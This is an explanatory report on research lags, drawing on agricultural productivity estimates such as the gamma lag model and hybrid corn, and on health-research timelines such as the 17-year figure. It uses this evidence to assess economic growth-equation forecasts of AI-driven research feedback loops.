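# Research lags and forecasts of AI-driven research feedback loops

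## Research lags and AI research loops: the basic ideas

A research lag is the time between doing research and its effect on productivity or health. Agricultural and health economists have measured such lags, and many last decades. Lags now matter for artificial intelligence too, because AI systems have begun to do part of the research that improves AI. In a feedback loop of this kind, better technology speeds up the research that improves the technology. The speed of an AI research loop depends partly on the lags within it.

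Hybrid corn is an example of a long research lag. By 1909 breeders knew that crossing two inbred lines of corn gave vigorous plants, but the inbred parents were too weak to produce seed on a commercial scale. In 1917 Donald F. Jones, of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved this problem by crossing four inbred lines in pairs and then crossing the offspring. In 1933 farmers made the first commercial plantings of Iowa 939, a hybrid that did well across several Midwestern states. Hybrids covered 80 percent of American corn land by 1950 and almost all of it by 1960. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) estimate in *Research Lags Revisited* that the whole process took 40 years or more, depending on which early experiments one counts.

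An AI model can help to train its successor. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Other companies use AI in similar ways. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee of one leading developer who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it to the public.

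The difference between the corn and the model is partly one of speed, but it is also one of kind. Better corn raises harvests and gives breeders better parent plants, yet it does not add a single breeder. A better AI model adds research labour. Even so, some waiting remains: a large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

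### Gestation, adoption and depreciation

A research lag begins with a gestation lag, during which the research has no effect. A wheat breeder, for example, crosses parent plants, grows the offspring in trials and selects the best, then spends several more years testing the selected lines and multiplying the seed. Alston and colleagues put the gestation lag at 5 to 10 years or longer for conventional breeding. Regulatory approval may have added another 5 to 10 years for genetically engineered crops.

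The adoption lag comes next. It is the time from a usable innovation to its wide use, and it often lasts another 5 to 10 years. During this time, farmers try the variety on their own land, breeders adapt it to other soils and climates, and food processors adjust to the new product. The lag can be much longer for a whole country than for any one place. Iowa went from 10 percent hybrid corn in 1936 to 90 percent in 1940, but hybrid corn took about 30 years to spread across all the states because breeders had to develop suitable seed for each region.

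The effect of research eventually fades. Economists call this depreciation, although knowledge does not physically wear out. A wheat variety that resists rust, a fungal disease, loses value when the fungus evolves or a better variety becomes available. The decline is rarely complete, because old varieties are used as parents of new ones. Of the 133 documented ancestors of Pioneer 2375, a wheat variety that went on sale in 1989, 31 date from before 1920.

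The effect of a year's research on a crop variety, plotted against time, therefore looks like a lopsided hill. It stays at zero for 5 to 10 years, climbs to a peak 15 to 25 years after the first spending, and declines for another ten years or more. For American agriculture as a whole, Alston and colleagues favour a smooth version of this curve, called the gamma lag model.

AI development goes through the same stages, but faster. The gestation lag for a new training method is the time it takes to test the method and train the model that uses it. Adoption inside the company can follow within days. The method depreciates when a later one makes it redundant.

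### Productivity and the knowledge stock

Economists measure the lag between research and its effect on productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. For a farm sector, the inputs include land, labour, machinery and fertilizer, and statisticians divide an index of total output by an index of total input. If farmers harvest 10 percent more from the same inputs, productivity has risen 10 percent. This measure is called total factor productivity (TFP) or multifactor productivity (MFP), and the two terms mean nearly the same thing. By 2002, productivity growth since 1949 accounted for 61 percent of the value of American farm output.

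Productivity in any year depends on research from many earlier years. Economists gather that research into a knowledge stock, a weighted sum of past research:

K(t) = w₀·R(t) + w₁·R(t−1) + w₂·R(t−2) + …

Here R(t) is research spending in year t, and each weight w measures how much research from a given number of years ago contributes today. Together the weights form the lag distribution, which expresses the lopsided hill in numbers. They are zero during the gestation lag, rise during adoption, and fall during depreciation.

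Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are zero for the first seven years, peak at year 20 and return to zero at year 35. If a government raised research spending in 2000 and kept it at the higher level, productivity would not change until 2008. It would then climb for almost three decades, fastest around 2020, and level off by 2035. Cuts would lower productivity with the same delay. Growth in American agricultural research spending slowed from the mid-1970s, and in 2008 Alston and colleagues warned that the main damage to productivity might still be to come.

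Research budgets tend to change smoothly from year to year, so economists can seldom separate the effect of spending 14 years ago from that of spending 15 years ago. They usually assume a general shape for how the effect of spending rises and falls over time, and estimate only a few numbers that define the curve. The assumed shape can then determine the result.

### An equation for the growth of ideas

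Forecasts of AI research loops mostly start from a different tradition, the theory of economic growth. Its standard equation comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles I. Jones (no connection with the corn breeder):

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In work on AI, A usually stands for the quality of software, for instance how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is, though other authors use the same letter for depreciation.

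The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers repeat one another's work and spend time on coordination. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by only 41 percent.

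The exponent β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role plainer:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With β above zero and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology improves; at β = 1, it halves every time A doubles. Steady growth therefore requires an ever larger research workforce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that past studies found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors.

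The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If research effort rises by 1 percent and stays there, technology will eventually be λ/β percent higher than it would have been otherwise. This ratio also governs the feedback loop.

### Closing the loop

The idea of the loop predates the equation. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

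Good's conclusion needs an extra premise. A machine may be able to design a better one, but each further improvement may be so much harder that progress dies down, as Cunningham and colleagues object. We can state the missing premise exactly using the growth equation.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, A:

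L = C · A

If a software improvement halves the computing power each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such gains to population growth among automated researchers. In Jones's original model, better technology also supports more people and so more researchers, but people take decades to grow up and train.

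Putting C · A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Technology now contributes to its own growth with an exponent of 1−β+λ, where the 1−β was already there and the λ comes from the growing AI workforce. With computing power fixed, the path of growth depends on whether that workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is smaller than β, the exponent is below 1 and the growth rate falls over time. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger than β, so that the return to research exceeds 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, and the growth rate keeps rising with no increase in chips or human researchers.

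In one example, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes the exponent 1.39. If software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress reaches ten times its initial pace within about 17 months.

Those inputs are questionable. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas the usual assumption is that duplicated effort makes output less than double. The underlying estimates also use the number of published authors as a proxy for research labour. In two of the three fields, plausible values for the return to research extend well below 1, where the loop would fade.

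Full automation is also a strong assumption, because people still do some of the work. New capabilities matter alongside efficiency, because they let AI take over tasks it could not do before. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged from a rough calculation that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

### The missing lag

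The growth equation has no gestation lag or adoption lag. Research done now raises A immediately, and the higher A immediately enlarges the AI workforce. The equation also has no depreciation, since A never falls and an old improvement counts as much as a new one. The effect of research over time is therefore a line that starts at full height and stays there, instead of the lopsided hill.

This simplification may be harmless when growth is slow. If technology takes 30 years to double, a delay of a few months hardly matters. But it matters a great deal in the example from Chan and colleagues, where the third doubling takes about 2.6 months, already less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If the doublings continued without end, the shrinking intervals would add up to roughly 19 months, at which point A would be infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity,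 which means only that a quantity in a model goes to infinity at a finite date. Chan and colleagues do not expect it to happen in reality, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

How much omitting the lag distorts a forecast depends on the loop. Better chips require factories, so the lags in a chip loop last years. Software improvements can be used in research almost immediately, and developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without a new full training run. Chan and colleagues give these as reasons to expect a fast software loop, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would limit its speed.

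*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) lists the effect of a deployment lag among the things the standard equation cannot show. One remedy is to make today's progress depend on an earlier level of technology. Ord writes this as dA/dt = f(A(t−T)), where f is whatever rule links technology to progress and T is the generation time, the time one pass through the loop takes.

A lag could affect an AI research loop in three ways. It might stop the loop if improvements lost their effect before the next generation could build on them. It could also slow the loop. If each pass takes three months, gains can compound only four times a year, however large each gain is. Or it could postpone the loop's effects without slowing the loop itself. For example, if farmers take ten years to adopt an AI-designed seed, they delay the harvest but not the next AI model, unless its development depends on that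 harvest or the money it brings in.

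## Agricultural estimates of how long research takes to raise productivity

Agriculture offers the best evidence on research lags because its records of research spending and productivity are long and detailed. American governments spent $1.12 million on agricultural research in 1889 and $4.62 billion in 2006, and economists have yearly figures for almost the whole period between. *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) has the richest data set. It covers research spending from 1890, spending on extension (advisory services that bring research to farmers) from 1915, and productivity in each of the 48 contiguous states from 1949 to 2002. Productivity rose by an average of 1.78 percent a year, ranging from 0.84 percent in Wyoming to 2.48 percent in North Carolina.

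In agriculture, the researchers are also separate from the users. Farmers receive the results of public research free, and the gain appears in their own productivity, whereas a manufacturer's accounts may count its scientists twice, once as research and once as ordinary labour. Economists have studied the link between agricultural research and productivity since the 1950s, and a review in 2000 collected more than 1,800 estimates of the return to agricultural research from 292 studies.

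Some of the benefit of agricultural research does not appear in productivity indexes, because maintenance research keeps yields from falling as pests and diseases evolve rather than raising them. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Innovation, Growth, and Structural Change in American Agriculture*, cite a 1986 survey of 744 agricultural scientists, which suggested that about a third of research on farm production was maintenance.

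### Why economists assume a shape

Even long records cannot separate the effects of spending in neighbouring years when budgets change smoothly. If research spending had grown by exactly 4 percent every year, any set of weights would produce a knowledge stock that also grew by 4 percent a year, so a 5-year lag would fit the data as well as a 50-year one. Only departures from steady growth, such as a sudden cut, help to identify the lag. American public spending on agricultural research did not grow quite so evenly, but it averaged 3.8 percent growth a year after inflation from 1889 to 2006.

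British data show that a good statistical fit proves little. *Modeling the length and shape of the R&D lag*, by Thirtle, Piesse and Schimmelpfennig, found that public research spending 12 years earlier explained 98 percent of the variation in British farm productivity, while average farm size, with no lag, explained 94 percent. Research spending and farm size had both risen for decades and then stopped rising, as had productivity.

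State records help in estimating the lag between research and productivity gains, because research budgets in Iowa and Nevada, for example, did not rise and fall together. But research in one state can also raise productivity in another. With 48 states, 49 sources of research (the states and the federal government) and lags of 0 to 50 years, there are about 120,000 possible effects to estimate from only 2,592 yearly observations of state productivity.

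The usual remedy is to assume a general shape for the lag. In 1979 the economist Zvi Griliches recommended choosing it from prior knowledge, as "a moderation of our demands on the data". Agricultural economists have mainly used a few shapes.

The inverted V is among the simplest lag shapes. The weights rise in a straight line to a peak and fall in a straight line back to zero. If the two sides are equally long, the total length alone determines every weight. Robert Evenson used this shape in a 1967 study of American farm production. The sharp peak is unrealistic for a crop variety that stays in wide use for several years before farmers replace it.

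Evenson and Wallace Huffman later adopted a trapezoidal lag. As Thirtle and colleagues describe it, the weights rise for seven years, stay level for six and decline for 20. The whole lag lasts 35 years, which leaves two years at the start with no effect. Many later studies used these numbers without testing them.

The gamma distribution replaces the straight edges with a smooth hump. Alston and colleagues preferred it because its two parameters can produce many curves, with early or late peaks and short or long tails, and the data can help choose among them.

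### The gamma weights

In the gamma model, the weight on research done k years ago is

wₖ = (k − g + 1)^(δ/(1−δ)) · λ^(k−g) / S

Here g is the gestation lag, and the weight is zero when k is less than g. S is the sum of the numerators over all the years the model allows, so the weights add up to 1. The parameters δ and λ, both between 0 and 1, only set the shape of the curve and are unrelated to the δ and λ in the growth equation.

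As the lag gets longer, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. When δ is close to 1, the first factor is a high power, so research has less effect in the early years. When λ is close to 1, the second factor shrinks slowly, so the effect takes longer to fade.

The best-fitting American model has δ = 0.90, λ = 0.70 and g = 0. The exponent δ/(1−δ) is then 9, and the numerator is (k + 1)⁹ · 0.7ᵏ. Between years 4 and 5, the first factor rises about 5.2-fold and the second falls by 30 percent, so the weight grows about 3.6-fold. Growth slows as k increases, to only 1 percent between years 23 and 24, and the weight begins to fall the next year. The weight therefore peaks at year 24, at 4.8 percent of the total, which is 11 times the weight at year 10.

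The table compares these weights with those of the trapezoid, whose sides it treats as straight lines.

| Years since the research | Gamma, share of total weight | Trapezoid, share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.5% | 23.1% |
| 10–19 | 20.0% | 48.1% |
| 20–29 | 45.0% | 25.6% |
| 30–39 | 26.7% | 3.2% |
| 40–50 | 7.8% | 0% |

The average lag is about 27 years under the gamma model and about 16 under the trapezoid. The gamma model sets the gestation lag at zero, but it behaves much as if the lag were long, because the years up to and including year 10 carry only about 1 percent of the weight. *The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, a review of the field by Alston, Pardey and colleagues, reports that important benefits can take as long as 10 to 15 years to arrive and then continue until 40 years or more after the initial spending.

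### Choosing the curve

Alston and colleagues tried 64 curves, combining eight values of δ with eight of λ, all from 0.60 to 0.95. For each curve, they built the knowledge stocks, estimated how productivity depended on those stocks and on the weather, and added up the squared errors. They chose the curve in the table because it had the smallest total.

The top-ranked curves fitted almost equally well, and the peaks of the best eight ranged from year 17 to year 27. The results also depended on limits the economists had set beforehand. They allowed lags of up to 50 years, partly because they already expected long ones, and they assumed that every state had the same curve and that extension worked as slowly as research. When they instead gave extension its own four-year lag, the estimated benefit to the country hardly changed, but the estimated benefit to the state that paid for the work fell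 by more than half.

The estimated peak also depends on the form of the equation. The preferred model uses logarithms, so a 1 percent rise in the knowledge stock always raises productivity by the same percentage. In their 2008 paper, Alston and colleagues report that the peak moved from year 24 to year 13 when they used a linear model, in which each extra unit of knowledge adds the same amount to productivity. The logarithmic model did better in statistical tests and is the usual choice in this field, but an 11-year shift from a change of equation suggests that the timing of the peak is much less certain than a single figure implies.

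Economists can calculate productivity from the quantities of outputs and inputs or from their prices, because rising productivity lets output prices fall relative to input prices. *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective* repeats part of the search using prices and finds a very similar curve. This makes it less likely that the long lag comes from errors in measuring quantities, but it does not test the gamma shape.

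### Spillovers and returns

A dairy state can use research from another dairy state more easily than research from a state that grows oranges. Alston and colleagues therefore weight research from elsewhere by how similar two states' farm output is. If fᵢₘ is the share of product m in the value of state i's output, the spillover weight between states i and j is

ωᵢⱼ = Σ fᵢₘfⱼₘ / √(Σ fᵢₘ² · Σ fⱼₘ²)

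where each sum runs over all products. The weight is 1 for states with identical output and 0 for states with no product in common. If one state earned 70 percent of its farm income from milk and 30 percent from corn, for example, and another had the reverse, the weight would be about 0.72.

In the preferred model, a 1 percent rise in a state's own knowledge stock raises its productivity by about 0.32 percent, and a 1 percent rise in the stock available from elsewhere adds about 0.24 percent. So if every state and the federal government permanently raised research spending by 1 percent, productivity would eventually be about 0.56 percent higher. That figure is a return to research as defined in the growth equation, but it excludes private research.

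On average, an extra dollar of state spending on research or extension brought benefits worth $21 to the state and $32 to the whole country. The gap was proportionally widest for states with little farming. A dollar spent in Rhode Island returned $2.40 there and $9.90 nationally, while a dollar spent in Iowa returned $57.80 and $69.20. A state that considers only its own farmers will therefore spend too little from the country's point of view. Spillovers also complicate the measurement of lags, because an economist who ignores them may credit a state's own past research with gains that came from research in neighbouring states.

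These ratios correspond to an annual return of about 9 percent for the state and 10 percent for the country. The calculation values benefits and costs as of 2002, with interest at 3 percent after inflation. At the national ratio of 32, a dollar spent in 1950 produced benefits worth about $149 by 2002, as much as a dollar deposited at about 10 percent a year.

Earlier studies usually reported far higher returns, often between 20 and 80 percent a year. They used the conventional internal rate of return, which assumes that farmers and consumers can reinvest every benefit at the same high rate that the research earns. The new estimates would also have been higher by that method, at 19 and 23 percent. Alston and colleagues show that the largest figures are implausible. If the roughly $4 billion that the United States spent on public agricultural research in 2005 earned 50 percent a year for 35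 years, the proceeds would exceed ten times the projected output of the world economy in 2040. Andersen (2019) notes that the right method is still in dispute.

The evidence for a large return does not depend on the gamma curve. Alston and colleagues also divided the value of productivity gains from 1949 to 2002 by the cost of research and extension from 1929 to 1982. The ratio was about 26 to 1 if public research produced all of the gains, and about 13 to 1 if it produced half. Economists can therefore be fairly confident that the research was worth much more than it cost, but much less confident about how long the gains took to arrive.

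### Histories of single technologies

The history of hybrid corn provides a separate check on the timing. A reasonable starting point is Donald Jones's four-parent cross of 1917. Seed sales began in Connecticut in 1920 and in Iowa in 1924, but farmers could not buy good seed in quantity until the early 1930s. A peak 24 years after Jones's work would fall in 1941, just after hybrids had taken over in Iowa and nine years before they covered 80 percent of the country's corn land. The lag would be longer if counted from 1905, when George Shull, whose work Jones built on, began his breeding experiments.

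Herbicide-tolerant soybeans took about as long to reach the market. The chemical company Monsanto began selling the herbicide glyphosate as Roundup in 1976. Glyphosate kills crops along with weeds, and in 1980 two scientists found that it does so by blocking a particular enzyme. Plant scientists could then look for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block and put its gene into a crop. A group led by Luca Comai tried a bacterial version in tobacco in 1983. Scientists first inserted a foreign gene into soybeans in 1987, and in 1990 Monsanto obtained a tolerant line with a gene from another bacterium. Field trials began in 1991 and sales in 1996, 16 years after the enzyme discovery.

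Genetically engineered corn followed a similar schedule, but farmers adopted it faster than hybrid corn. Monsanto set up its molecular biology group in 1981, and the first engineered corn went on sale in 1996. By 2008, engineered varieties covered 80 percent of American corn land. Reaching that share took 13 years, compared with 19 for hybrids, mainly because farmers in all the states started at about the same time. A 24-year lag from 1981 would end in 2005, when adoption was well advanced.

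These histories fit the gamma curve better than the trapezoid. The trapezoid puts about half of the effect in the first 15 years after the research, when the soybean was not yet on sale, while the gamma curve puts about 6 percent there. In their 2008 paper, Alston and colleagues conclude that the trapezoid probably peaks too early and may describe adoption alone better than research and adoption together.

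Tractors show how long adoption alone can take. Fewer than 5 percent of American farms had one before 1920, and the share levelled off only in the early 1970s, at almost 90 percent. Adoption took this long partly because manufacturers kept changing the product, so a farmer who saw no use for a tractor in 1920 might want a later model with rubber tyres and hydraulic lifts. Small farms were also closing, which raised the share of farms with tractors without any new purchases. Electricity spread faster, from 7 percent of farms in 1920 to more than 90 percent about 30 years later. The share of farms with telephones fell from 40 percent in 1920 to 25 percent in 1940 before it recovered.

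Wheat provides a check based on many varieties rather than a single famous invention. The average age of the varieties in American fields, weighted by area, fell from about 33 years in the 1920s to 13 in the 1960s, and has since settled at around 10. Alston and colleagues add the 5 to 10 years that breeding takes, allow for some variation, and estimate that the average lag between wheat research and its effect on yields may be 15 to 25 years. This is shorter than the gamma curve's 27-year average, but it does not count the later varieties that breeders develop from the old ones.

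All this evidence favours a long lag, but it does not establish a peak at year 24. Historians of technology tend to study major successes, which may take longer than ordinary improvements. Advice from an extension officer can help a farmer within a year, and the curve for total spending averages over all these kinds of work.

The lag also measures the time until research helps farmers, but other researchers can often use a result much sooner. In Mexico, for instance, the wheat breeder Norman Borlaug grew two generations a year by moving seed between a coastal site and the highlands. This cut the time to develop a variety from about 10 years to about 5, and each new variety could serve as a parent before most farmers had planted it. The generation time of a feedback loop depends on how soon researchers can use a result, which farm productivity data do not measure.

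### Estimates that differ

The peak comes earlier in the British estimates. Thirtle and colleagues tried to fit a gamma curve to British farm productivity, but the calculation did not converge. They took this as a sign that the gamma curve, with its quick rise and long tail, was the wrong shape for Britain. They then used the beta distribution, which can also rise slowly and drop quickly. The fitted curve had that shape until they added patents on farm machinery and chemicals as a measure of private research, which made it almost symmetrical.

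The best model from Thirtle and colleagues is a bell-shaped curve with a clear effect from year 7 to year 21, and it implies a conventional return of 26 percent a year. Another version has two peaks, at years 3 and 20, and implies a return of 71 percent. It shows no detectable effect from year 11 to year 17, the years that most of the other models weight most heavily. Two peaks would make sense if the British government funded both practical work with quick results and basic research with slow ones. The single-peaked model fits better, but Thirtle and colleagues do not rule out the other.

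The shorter British lag may partly reflect shorter records. The spending figures begin in 1940, and the main models allowed for lags of less than 30 years, which is too short to reveal a peak at year 24 followed by a long tail. The government began to cut research in 1982, and British productivity growth fell from almost 2 percent a year to 0.2 percent after 1983. If research takes seven years to have a clear effect, the cuts should not have mattered until about 1989. Something else must have contributed to the slowdown, and patents in both fields had stopped growing by the 1980s.

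The effect of adding patents is a reason for caution about the American estimates. Alston and colleagues leave private research out of their model because long enough records do not exist, even though companies pay for about half of American agricultural research. If company research works faster than public research, or depends on it, leaving it out could shift the American curve as well.

The economists Jean-Paul Chavas and Tom Cox found that private agricultural research has its greatest effect after 5 to 10 years, and public research after 15 to 25, according to UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Payoff Differences From Public And Private AG Research*. They attribute the difference to companies spending most of their research money on products they expect to sell soon, while public laboratories do more basic research. There are exceptions, such as Monsanto's soybean,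 which the company took 16 years to bring to market. The kind of research seems to matter at least as much as who funds it. In South Africa, where public research concentrates on adapting existing technology to local conditions, an earlier study cited by Thirtle and colleagues found a lag of no more than nine years.

Baldos, Viens and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the uncertainty directly in *R&D Spending, Knowledge Capital, and Agricultural Productivity Growth*. They used Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of plausible values for each parameter and revise it using the data. Preliminary results from a 2015 conference draft, *On the linkages in U.S. public R&D spending, knowledge capital*, put the peak at about year 23 in a logarithmic model and year 18 in a linear one. The curves were flatter than the original gamma curve, and the uncertainty was greatest for the earliest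 and latest years.

The agreement on a peak near year 24 is weaker support than it seems, because the draft took its starting values from the earlier American estimates. More than a century of spending records and six decades of productivity figures barely narrowed the choice of curve in the logarithmic model, where the plausible range for δ and λ was as wide after the calculation as before it.

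## Health research estimates of the time from discovery to practice

Health researchers have also measured research lags, but usually by dating events. For example, they might count the years between the first paper on a drug and the first national guideline to recommend it. The best-known result is that medical research takes 17 years on average to reach practice.

The usual source for the 17-year figure is Balas and Boren (2000). In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) checked how 135 recent articles had cited it. Of these, 77 repeated the figure, and another 28 cited the paper to support the view that research takes too long to reach patients.

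### The 17-year figure

Balas and Boren reached 17 years by adding up results from separate studies, each covering one part of the process. In the same paper, they did their own analysis of how quickly doctors took up the findings of a landmark study in each of nine areas of medicine, and found that use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, use reaches 50 percent after 15.6 years. The evidence takes 6.3 of those years to get into reviews and textbooks, and doctors take the other 9.3 to act on it. The 15.6-year figure (50 divided by 3.2) is based on a steady rise from zero, but adoption often starts slowly and then speeds up, as it did with hybrid corn in Iowa.

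*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research. Three of them gave a figure of 17 years, but for different intervals. Balas and Boren estimated 17 years from original research to use in practice. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. The chain was 17 years long for three of the advances, 13 for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies to breathe, and 21 for intravenous feeding. Wratschko's book on the drug industry gave a range of 10 to 17 years from the discovery of a drug to its sale.

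Even the original sum is uncertain, because one of the studies Balas and Boren used reported a range of 6 to 13 years. When Morris and colleagues included the full range, the total became 17 to 23 years.

Other papers in the review measured different intervals. American drugs took about 7.5 years from the first clinical tests to approval. A set of histories of drug discoveries found an average of 28 years, with a range of 11 to 67, from the research that made a drug possible to its arrival on the market. One study traced the electrocardiogram back 306 years. Only one of the 23 papers followed research all the way to use in practice. Morris and colleagues suspect that estimates may agree on 17 years partly because citation indexes and people's memories do not go back far enough to reveal much longer lags.

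### How researchers date the lag

One method starts from a well-known treatment and searches for its first appearance in the scientific record. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this in *Science* in 2008. They chose treatments for which at least one article from 1990 to 2004 had claimed a benefit and later collected 1,000 or more citations. There were 32 such treatments, according to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on the study. They measured the lag from the first paper on making or isolating the substance, or the first patent if that came earlier, to the first of the highly cited articles. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years, according to the results quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*. When they counted from the first description of any drug in the same class, the median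 rose to 27 years.

Later studies contradicted some of those highly cited claims or found weaker effects. The median lag for these claims was 44 years, compared with about 17 for claims that held up or had not been challenged. Vitamin E and oestrogen, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits from them. The 24-year median therefore partly reflects long gaps between the discovery of old substances and mistaken new claims about them.

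Clinical guidelines provide a much larger sample. They cite the research behind their treatment advice, so the average age of the cited papers indicates how long research takes to influence recommendations. Buxton and colleagues used this method in 2008 to estimate the return on British medical research. They settled on a lag of 17 years for cardiovascular disease and 12 for mental health, as they report in *Our contribution, our conclusions and main reservations, and a research agenda*. Earlier studies had little evidence about the lag. One Australian study compared research spending with health gains in the same year, and a later one assumed a lag of 40 years.

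*Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* applies the guideline method to cancer, using 4,407 papers cited in 22 British guidelines. The papers' average age was 8 years and their median age 6, though the oldest was published 88 years before the guideline that cited it. Adding about 7 years for the time from grant award to publication and from recommendation to use gives a total of 15 years. Almost half of the estimate is therefore an allowance that the cited papers do not test. Glover, Montague and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research*, used the same method to estimate a lag of 16 years for conditions such as arthritis and back pain.

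The age of cited papers also depends on how people write guidelines. In *Differential research impact in cancer practice guidelines’ evidence base*, the average gap between a paper's publication and the guideline citing it was 5.8 years for a European medical society and 8.4 years for British bodies. This does not mean that British patients waited longer. If a guideline committee keeps citing a classic trial, the trial looks slower to reach practice with every revision. The growth of medical publishing makes the average gap look shorter, because there are more recent papers to cite than old ones.

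Doctors also don't always wait for evidence or a guideline before using a treatment. Morris and colleagues cite research on heart attacks which found that a review of the evidence for clot-dissolving drugs took six years to produce a standard recommendation, while doctors had widely used another drug, lidocaine, as a preventive treatment for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

More recent data show much shorter lags for one step. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* follows papers into UpToDate, an online reference that more than a million clinicians use. Half of the papers that editors added between 2011 and 2020 were no more than about a year old, and editors added large clinical trials even sooner. They update the site continuously, whereas a guideline may go years without revision. But a new reference in UpToDate shows only that an editor noticed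 the paper, and doctors may not have changed what they do.

Econometric studies estimate the lag without tracing the histories of individual treatments. Toole (2011), in *The Impact of Public Basic Research on Industrial Innovation*, compared the number of new drugs in six therapeutic markets with US National Institutes of Health funding for academic laboratories from 1955 to 1996. The model accounted for drug companies' own research and the size of each market. Differences between markets help to identify the lag, much as differences between states do in the farm data. For an average new drug, 17 to 24 years passed between the public funding and the company's application for approval. This estimate does not include the time regulators take to decide and doctors take to adopt the drug.

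Toole also found that a 1 percent rise in the stock of public basic research eventually led to 1.8 percent more new drugs. This figure is not comparable with the 0.56 percent rise in farm productivity from a similar increase in research, because farm productivity is a level built up by past research, while the number of new drugs is a rate of new additions.

### Where the time goes

Case studies take more work per treatment, but they can show which stages take the longest. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) reconstructed seven histories from British medicine, using published papers, interviews and court records of patent disputes. They started counting when someone had defined a treatment and selected it for testing, which for a drug usually meant its first synthesis. They stopped when a national effort began to bring the treatment into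 wide use in the United Kingdom.

The table shows four of the histories, in years. Amlodipine lowers blood pressure, and olanzapine is an antipsychotic. The screening programme checks people for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking treatment, used here to treat depression. Phase I drug trials test safety in a few people, phase II trials look for early signs of benefit, and phase III trials test the treatment on a large scale.

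| Stage, counted only until the next one starts | Amlodipine | Olanzapine | Aneurysm screening | CBT | Work that can overlap with the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to first research in humans | 3 | 4 | 0 | 15 | Laboratory and animal research |
| Phase I to phase II | 1 | 2 | 1 | n/a | Laboratory research |
| Phase II to phase III | 2 | 5 | 5 | n/a | Phase II trials and their publication |
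| Phase III (for CBT, first human research) to first review of the evidence | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 | Further trials, approval, first sales |
| Review to first national policy or guideline | 7 | 4 | 5 | 12 | Trials after launch, use by doctors |
| Policy to national roll-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 26 | 49 | |

The rows add up to the totals only because Hanney and colleagues stopped counting each stage when the next one began. In the screening case, a community study that served as the phase II trial ran from 1984 to 1991, but the first large randomized trial began in 1989, so the researchers counted five years for this stage instead of seven. Adding up the full length of every stage would count those two years twice. Adding up stage lengths from different studies, as Balas and Boren did, risks the same double counting.

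Adding the median times for successive steps can also underestimate the median total time. For one group of AIDS trials in the review by Morris and colleagues, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to journal submission, and 0.8 years from submission to publication. These sum to 4.8 years, but the median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years. Some trials were slow at one step but not the next, and the median for each step does not reflect how long the longest delays were.

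The two drugs moved fairly quickly through the early stages, partly because companies had a commercial reason to hurry. Amlodipine went from synthesis to phase III in 6 years and olanzapine in 11. The later stages took another 17 and 9 years respectively, but many patients got the drugs sooner. Olanzapine was already on sale when the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, recommended it in 2002. NICE had only recently begun to issue clinical guidelines, so part of the apparent delay arose because there had been no one to write them earlier.

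Regulatory approval takes up a small part of the total time. In the American figures, companies applied for approval about 6 years after clinical testing began and received it about a year and a half later.

Much of the time taken to bring cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) into practice was at the start and end of the process. Fifteen years passed before the first research in humans. Another ten passed between the first national policy and wide use because the health service had too few trained therapists. A national programme later paid to train more. A drug company can expand production much more easily than a health service can train people to deliver a complex therapy.

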